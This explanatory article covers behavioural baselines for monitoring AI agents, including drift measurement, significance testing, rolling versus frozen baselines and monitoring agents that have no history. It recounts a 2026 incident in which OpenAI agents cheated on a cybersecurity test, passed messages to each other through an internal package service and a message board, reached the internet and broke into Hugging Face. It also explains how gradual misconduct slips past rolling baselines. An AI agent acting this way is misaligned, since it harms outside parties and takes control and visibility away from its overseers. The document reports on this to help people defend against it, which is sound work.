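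| Tool | The supplier lookup returns account numbers in a new format | Repeat a fixed set of calls to the tool and compare the results |
| Task mix | The company buys a building firm, and large invoices become common | Count the invoices of each type, and keep a baseline for each |
| Policy | The approval limit rises to $8,000 | Rewrite the rule first, then relearn from runs under the new policy |

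Using the same 200 stored invoices keeps the task mix constant, so if the new version behaves differently, the invoices cannot be the reason. The test copy must not be able to make real payments.

Tools can change without notice to the company that uses them. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed the same calls to agents' tools at intervals over 77 days and found seven tools whose results drifted, after excluding three others, including one that had changed only because of the computer running the test. If the invoice agent's lookup started returning account numbers with spaces, the rule that compares accounts could block every payment, although the agent had done nothing differently.

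### Measurements of drift in 2026

The most useful study of drift in a working agent comes from Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*. They followed Zara, an agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 interviews for problems such as delays, interruptions and poor conversation structure. Zhang and Esposito compared the scores with a log of changes to the agent.

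After adjustment for differences between reviewers, the agent's reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations. It also changed noticeably in the periods between the three logged updates. By an estimate based on the size of these unexplained changes, an evaluation becomes too uncertain to be much use after about five weeks, when its uncertainty is as large as the biggest change seen at an update.

They call the five-week figure imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes. Changes in the candidates may also have caused some of the movement. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% between March and May, and applicants increasingly came from sources other than referrals. The study measured interview quality rather than the order of tool calls, so five weeks is not a rule for the invoice agent, but the finding is a good reason to repeat tests on a schedule as well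 as after updates.

The best schedule depends on cost. Under simplifying assumptions, including large review samples, Zhang and Esposito derive the interval between evaluations as

$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one evaluation, $q$ is the variance that drift adds each week, and $\kappa$ is the cost of each unit of uncertainty. If drift adds variance four times as fast, the company should test twice as often.

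The scores depended nearly as much on the reviewers as on the agent. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer did, so the unadjusted trend was flat and hid almost all of the improvement. Similarly, if a new clerk confirms half as many alarms as the last one did, the monitor's precision will appear to halve. Giving both clerks some of the same alarms would reveal the difference, and the same precaution applies when a company updates a language model that reviews alarms.

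Other evidence from 2026 concerns models that changed while their names stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name in the provider's interface. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

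*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the same test on the same dated version of GPT-4o found a strong effect in May and none in June. The paper describes a silent update as the only plausible explanation. However, the June result was exactly zero in all eight runs, which could also indicate a fault in the test.

A change to the surrounding service can have a similar effect. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to Mistral's chatbot every day. When the account moved to a new interface in late September, the chatbot's average score for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50 in a single step. An agent that depends on a hosted service faces the same risk.

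*Agent Drift* (2026) reports that, in a simulation, detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions. This number reflects the simulation's assumptions and is not a measurement, so it is no basis for a testing schedule.

### Testing whether behaviour has changed

Suppose the agent requested approval in 36 of the original 200 runs, but in only 20 of 200 recent ones. The share has fallen from 18% to 10%. To see whether chance could explain this, the company can divide the difference by the variation expected if nothing had changed, using the combined share of 14%:

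$$z = \frac{0.18 - 0.10}{\sqrt{0.14 \times 0.86 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 2.3$$

If nothing had changed, a value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time. The fall in approvals has a value of 2.3, so it is probably real. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts a method from clinical psychology, with the same cut-off, to compare versions of a language model.

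The test does not show why approvals fell. The invoices may have got smaller, or the agent may have started to skip approvals. Counting the invoices over $5,000 shows which happened. If there were 20 and all had approval, the agent is behaving correctly and the task mix has changed. If there were 36, the agent paid or abandoned 16 without approval. The written rule would have blocked any unapproved payments, so it is also worth checking that every payment still passes through the monitor.

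The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but invoices often arrive in groups. If one building project produced most of the large invoices in the first sample, the uncertainty is greater than calculated and 2.3 may not be unusual.

Repeated testing also causes false alarms. A company that tests 12 independent quantities every week has a 46% chance each week of at least one value beyond 1.96, even if nothing has changed. A stricter cut-off of about 2.9 would reduce this to about 5%.

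Large samples create the opposite problem. With 10,000 runs in each period, a change from 18% to 19.1% would exceed the cut-off, although it hardly matters. The company should therefore decide in advance how large a change has to be before anybody investigates.

Comparing two versions on stored invoices also requires an estimate of how much the same version's results vary between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which results from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. The company can process the 200 invoices twice with the old version before trying the new one. If the old version takes a different route on six invoices the second time, a difference on nine with the new version is little evidence of a change, but a difference on 30 is clear evidence.

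### How automatic updating absorbs misconduct

The software could instead relearn the baseline continually from recent runs, which would avoid all this work. AWS recommends such rolling updates, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. The warning is fair, because suppliers raise their prices and the company's business changes.

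But a rolling baseline can also learn misconduct that grows slowly enough. Suppose a supplier with an accomplice in the purchasing department sends an invoice every week, starting at $1,000. The monitor holds any invoice more than 20% above the average of that supplier's last four. If the supplier raises each invoice by 5%, and the accomplice writes a matching order each time, no invoice is more than about 13% above the average. After 32 weeks, the supplier is charging $4,765 a week, still below the approval limit, and the monitor has raised no alarm. A limit fixed at 20% above the original $1,000 would have stopped the fourth increase.

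*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulation. The agent gradually moved from low-risk tools to medium-risk ones. One detector compared the agent's recent mix of tools with the agent's own history. Its score rose to 0.388, then fell to 0.270 by the end of the run because the history had come to include the new behaviour. A second detector used a reference frozen at the start, and its score did not fall in this way.

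The frozen detector was not clearly better in other respects. Its score rose only from about 0.15 to 0.22 in this scenario, and it reached its alarm threshold of 0.20 about 200 steps after the change began. The two detectors' scores use different scales, so their sizes can't be compared. The result supports keeping a frozen reference, but it comes from one author's simulation and does not show how often agents drift in this way.

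It makes sense to keep both a rolling baseline and a frozen reference. The rolling baseline can drive daily alarms, while a monthly comparison with the frozen reference can reveal changes that have built up slowly. The comparison will also flag legitimate growth, so somebody has to explain each large difference. The company should replace the reference only when a named person has decided that the new behaviour is acceptable, never automatically on a schedule.

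### Reviewing a new baseline before adoption

Each baseline should have a version number and a record of the runs it came from, the agent's model and prompt, the thresholds and the person who approved it. If a new baseline turns out to accept bad behaviour, the company can return to the old one and check every run since the change.

Before adopting a new version, the company can run it beside the current one on the same traffic and look at the runs on which they disagree. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for updates to language-model systems, which works for monitors too:

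$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\bigl[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\bigr]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives for case $x$, such as "accept" or "flag". Suppose the current baseline flags 210 of last week's 7,000 runs. The new one drops 80 of those flags and adds 20 others, for a total of 150. The two versions disagree on 100 runs, so $D$ is about 1.4%.

*RADE* treats a disagreement as a reason to look at the case, not as an error in itself. The 80 runs that the new baseline would start to accept deserve the most attention, because any misconduct it has learned to treat as normal would be among them. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take a clerk more than 13 hours, but grouping them by cause should make this much quicker. If 60 are repeated lookups and 20 involve larger payments, the clerk can check a few of the lookups and focus on the payments.

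*RADE* recommends testing every update on a fixed set of cases, which keeps results comparable over time, and a fresh set, which reflects new conditions. For the invoice agent, the fixed set would contain the replayed faults and some rare legitimate runs, such as credit notes. The fresh set would be last week's runs. If a new baseline reduces false alarms on the fresh set but misses a fault the old one caught, it should not go into use until somebody has found out why.

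The reviewer should also be independent of the people whose work the baseline covers. In the example of the rising invoices, the natural person to ask would be an employee in purchasing, who could describe each increase as a normal price change. Someone in finance should compare the increases with the supplier's contract instead.

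## What can be detected without an adequate baseline

Without a baseline, a monitor can still detect known bad patterns and enforce fixed limits, but it cannot determine whether a permitted action is unusual for the agent.

Suppose the invoice agent emails suppliers in 300 of its 1,000 runs one Tuesday. It has permission to send email, and none of the messages looks wrong. In the original log, it emailed a supplier in 8 of 200 runs. At that rate, about 40 of Tuesday's runs would include an email, so a monitor with the log would flag the 300. The cause could be that many invoices arrived without order numbers, or that the agent can no longer read the numbers in a new invoice layout. A monitor without the log would have nothing to compare the 300 with, so nobody would investigate.

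Permissions do not fill this gap. Simon Hunt, chief product officer at the monitoring vendor Securonix, says they show whether an agent may open a document store, but offer little insight when it suddenly retrieves far more documents than usual.

Written prohibitions such as the approval rule still work from the agent's first run, but they cannot show that 300 permitted emails are unusual.

### How common the gap is

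In November 2026, Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective.

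The split may partly reflect which organisations have a baseline. Only about half of the respondents' organisations keep baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins, and an organisation without an agent baseline is unlikely to call itself effective.

Other answers are harder to reconcile. IT Brew reports that 87% of respondents described behavioural baselining in general as mostly or comprehensively operational, yet 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. About 72% also thought they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software identities than from people, although fewer of them keep baselines for software than for people. All of these figures are respondents' opinions of their own organisations, not measurements of how well the baselines work.

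Abnormal AI benefits if readers conclude that agents need baselines and that many companies lack them. Independent figures are hard to find. The NIST workshops recorded similar obstacles, including missing inventories of agents, but did not count how many organisations face them. The survey is fair evidence that the gap is common, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Four agents without a usable history

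A new agent that runs as often as the invoice agent will lack an adequate baseline for only a short time. An agent that prepares a company's quarterly accounts would need 50 years to complete 200 runs, so in practice it will always depend on written rules.

An agent created for a single job never builds up a history of its own. A security chief at a software company described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. Help Net Security explains that a security team may see the network traffic from such an agent but struggle to tell which agent produced it.

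If a program creates many such agents from the same template, the company can keep one baseline for the template. For example, the invoice agent might start a new helper to read each scanned invoice, and 1,000 helpers a day would soon provide enough runs. The log must record each helper's template and the program that started it. An alarm may still come too late, because just over half of the survey's respondents said their organisations typically need at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly, so for a 30-second job the monitor has to block dangerous calls itself.

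A general-purpose agent has the opposite problem, because it may have thousands of logged runs but few that resemble the next one. Suppose an office assistant takes any request from any employee, and 180 of its 200 logged runs each have an order of calls that appears in no other run. The Good–Turing estimate, which was 3% for the invoice agent, would be 90%, so a monitor that flagged every unfamiliar order would flag about nine in ten new runs.

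If the company describes the assistant's behaviour more coarsely, for example by the systems it uses and the amount of data it reads, an assistant that legitimately uses every system will rarely look unusual. To judge whether it had a reason to open the payroll records, somebody has to know what the employee asked it to do.

The hardest case is an agent that has misbehaved from the start, because its history includes the misconduct. In a real case from July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In its August technical report, OpenAI traces the earlier behaviour to Artifactory, an internal service meant to supply agents with software packages. Agents first wrote a file of their own to it on 20 April. On 12 May an agent left a message there for other agents, and by 26 May agents had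 used the service to reach the internet.

A profile learned from June's logs would probably have treated messages in Artifactory as normal, and more data from the same months would not have helped. OpenAI had given the agents credentials that allowed them to write these messages, so checking permissions would not have helped either. A rule based on the purpose of the service, such as "agents may download packages but may not write files", could have exposed the behaviour.

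### Fixed limits and decoys

A company can set a limit without a log by basing it on the loss it can bear. Suppose it decides that the invoice agent may pay any one supplier at most $15,000 a day without a manager's approval. In the earlier example of 40 fraudulent invoices for $4,800 each, the agent would make three payments, and the monitor would hold the fourth. The company would lose $14,400 instead of $192,000.

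Nobody knows in advance how much legitimate work such a limit will stop. A building supplier that sends five invoices for $4,000 on the same day would reach the limit too, and without a log, the company can't tell whether this happens twice a year or ten times a day. The company can run the limit in a mode that only records, but then it is collecting the history it lacked.

Decoys are another option. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems after the intrusion. For the invoice agent, the company could create a fictitious supplier that no real invoice mentions, and raise an alarm if the agent looks it up or pays it. This should cause very few false alarms because the agent has no legitimate reason to use the record. But it will miss most misconduct, since an agent can do plenty of damage without touching the decoy.

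### Comparison with similar agents

If the invoice agents at five subsidiaries email suppliers in 3% to 5% of runs and the agent at a sixth does so in 30%, the sixth agent is worth reviewing, even in its first week.

But this comparison works only if the other agents behave well, and agents that share a model and similar instructions can easily share a fault. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in the OpenAI case, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. An agent that posted there would not have stood out from the others that did. The general-purpose assistant may have no suitable peers, since another department's assistant does different work.

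### Judging a run against its task

A monitor can also compare a run with the agent's assignment. A language model reads the task and the trace, then decides whether the steps make sense. If a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay invoice 1042 and the agent looks up 300 suppliers, the mismatch is obvious without any past runs. This comparison is therefore the most promising substitute for a baseline when monitoring the general-purpose assistant.

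In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well small language models can do this. They began with successful runs from an existing collection of 13 tasks in five areas: reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and physical tasks such as household chores. A model checked the runs and kept 34,436 of 37,625. The researchers then altered a step in each run and had a strong language model continue from there. This produced 31,742 anomalous runs, which they paired with their originals to make a balanced set of 63,484.

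The anomalies are of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers:

- The agent fails because of faulty reasoning or a wrong action.
- It completes the task but takes unnecessary steps.
- It carries on although the task is impossible or already complete.

The researchers chose which step to alter, so they knew where each problem began. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the labelled type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its labelled location in 94.5%.

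Each model had to decide whether a run was anomalous and, if so, identify the first faulty step. The last row of the table shows a Qwen3-4B model that the researchers trained on 90% of the data. The other models received instructions but no training for the task.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
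| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3-4B) | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |

Training improved models' ability to detect problems moderately and their ability to locate them much more. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right step number and described the problem in words that at least loosely matched the reference. Liu and colleagues required the description because models could score about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often by guessing. The location matters to a clerk almost as much as the alarm, because it determines how much of the run the clerk has to read.

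The researchers also trained a version without the physical tasks and then tested it on them. Its F1 score was 83.1%, compared with 70.9% for the untrained model and 83.8% for a version trained on all five areas. It identified the faulty step in 38.3% of cases, compared with 52.5% for the fully trained version. A judge can apparently learn about errors from other agents' runs, which is encouraging for agents without a history. However, the researchers made all the anomalies with the same procedure, so the model may have partly learned to recognise signs of that procedure.

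Liu and colleagues conclude that larger general-purpose models do not solve the problem, but the largest model they tested had only 8 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are far more capable, so these results are weak evidence of how well they would perform. The language model used as a judge in the VIGIL comparison caught two thirds of the bad runs with few false alarms, so general-purpose judges can be useful, though they are far from perfect.

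The scores also don't measure how well a judge detects harm, because about a third of the anomalies were successful runs with wasted steps, such as cleaning an object twice. A judge trained on this data might flag a harmless second supplier lookup as readily as a payment to the wrong account. TrajAD's precision and recall imply a false alarm on roughly one normal run in six. At that rate, the invoice agent would trigger about 170 false alarms a day, far more than one clerk could investigate.

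Judging each run separately would not reveal the problem with the 300 emails on Tuesday either, because each email may be appropriate for its invoice and only the total is unusual.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The accounts of OpenAI and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give the following detection record:

| Date | Who noticed | Signal | Response |
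|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | A security tool reported a port sweep, a search for open network connections | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI | An alert followed an outage of Artifactory, which heavy agent activity had caused | Staff found that agents had administrator-level control, took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
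| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Its anomaly-detection system connected several signals | Staff removed the intruder and published a disclosure |
| 19 July | OpenAI | A security tool reported unusual identity-related requests by Artifactory accounts | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies linked their investigations |

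OpenAI had two alerts before the intrusion but did not link its agents to it until a week after it ended. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July came from later activity against OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The intrusion at Hugging Face is the best evidence for anomaly detection. The company's system uses a language model to sort security data, and the combination of signals exposed the intrusion. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's later account, in which thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a timeline of about 17,600 recovered actions. A monitor that examined each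 event separately could easily have missed the attack.

Hugging Face does not explain in its disclosure what its system treated as normal, so readers cannot tell how much a learned baseline contributed. The system monitored Hugging Face's own infrastructure rather than the agents, which belonged to another company, so the case is indirect evidence about what an agent's owner could detect with a baseline of the agent's tool calls.

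The evidence that a baseline would have helped OpenAI is weaker. Responders knew about the message board as early as 27 June, but leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A third alarm might have led somebody to stop the tests, or OpenAI might have responded as it did to the first. A baseline learned from that spring's logs might not have raised an alarm.

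Known patterns did produce a useful signal. A port sweep is suspicious whatever an agent normally does, and the tool that reported it gave OpenAI two weeks' warning. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy rather than its individual moves. Elastic, a security vendor, says its existing rules cover the types of behaviour involved. But Elastic matched its rules to the attack afterwards, which is much easier than raising a clear alarm at the time.

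OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. This monitor examines agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or evasion, so it is closer to a judge than to a learned baseline. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight and about its own product, and it gives no false alarm rate.

A new response rule addresses the failure of 27 June more directly. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alarm to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the test would have stopped unless somebody could show that the port sweep was harmless.

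No independent review covers how the incidents were detected, so the record depends on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish about themselves. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI set those dates, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators' scope statement, which beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces, excludes the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process.

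### Unusual is not harmful, and normal is not safe

Even a good baseline only shows that a run is unusual. In Help Net Security's account of the survey, a healthcare security leader describes authorised users who open a system several times in three months, then not again for up to a year. A monitor that treats their return as suspicious will flag people for doing their jobs. Hunt lists four possible explanations for a change in an agent's behaviour: misuse, an intruder, a gradual change in configuration, or a legitimate new use. These can look identical in the log. Three hundred emails in a day could fit any of them, and a clerk has to open some of the invoices to find out which.

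Normal behaviour can be harmful too. Suppose that in all eight R-L-E runs in the original log, the agent helped the supplier find the missing number by attaching the company's full list of open orders, which disclosed other suppliers' prices. A ninth email with the list attached would match the baseline, and the monitor would be more likely to raise an alarm if the agent stopped attaching it.

An actor who knows the baseline may also deliberately stay within it. Rules about consequences are harder to evade this way than a profile of habits. For example, a rule can forbid the agent to pay any account other than the one in the supplier's record, however ordinary the run looks.
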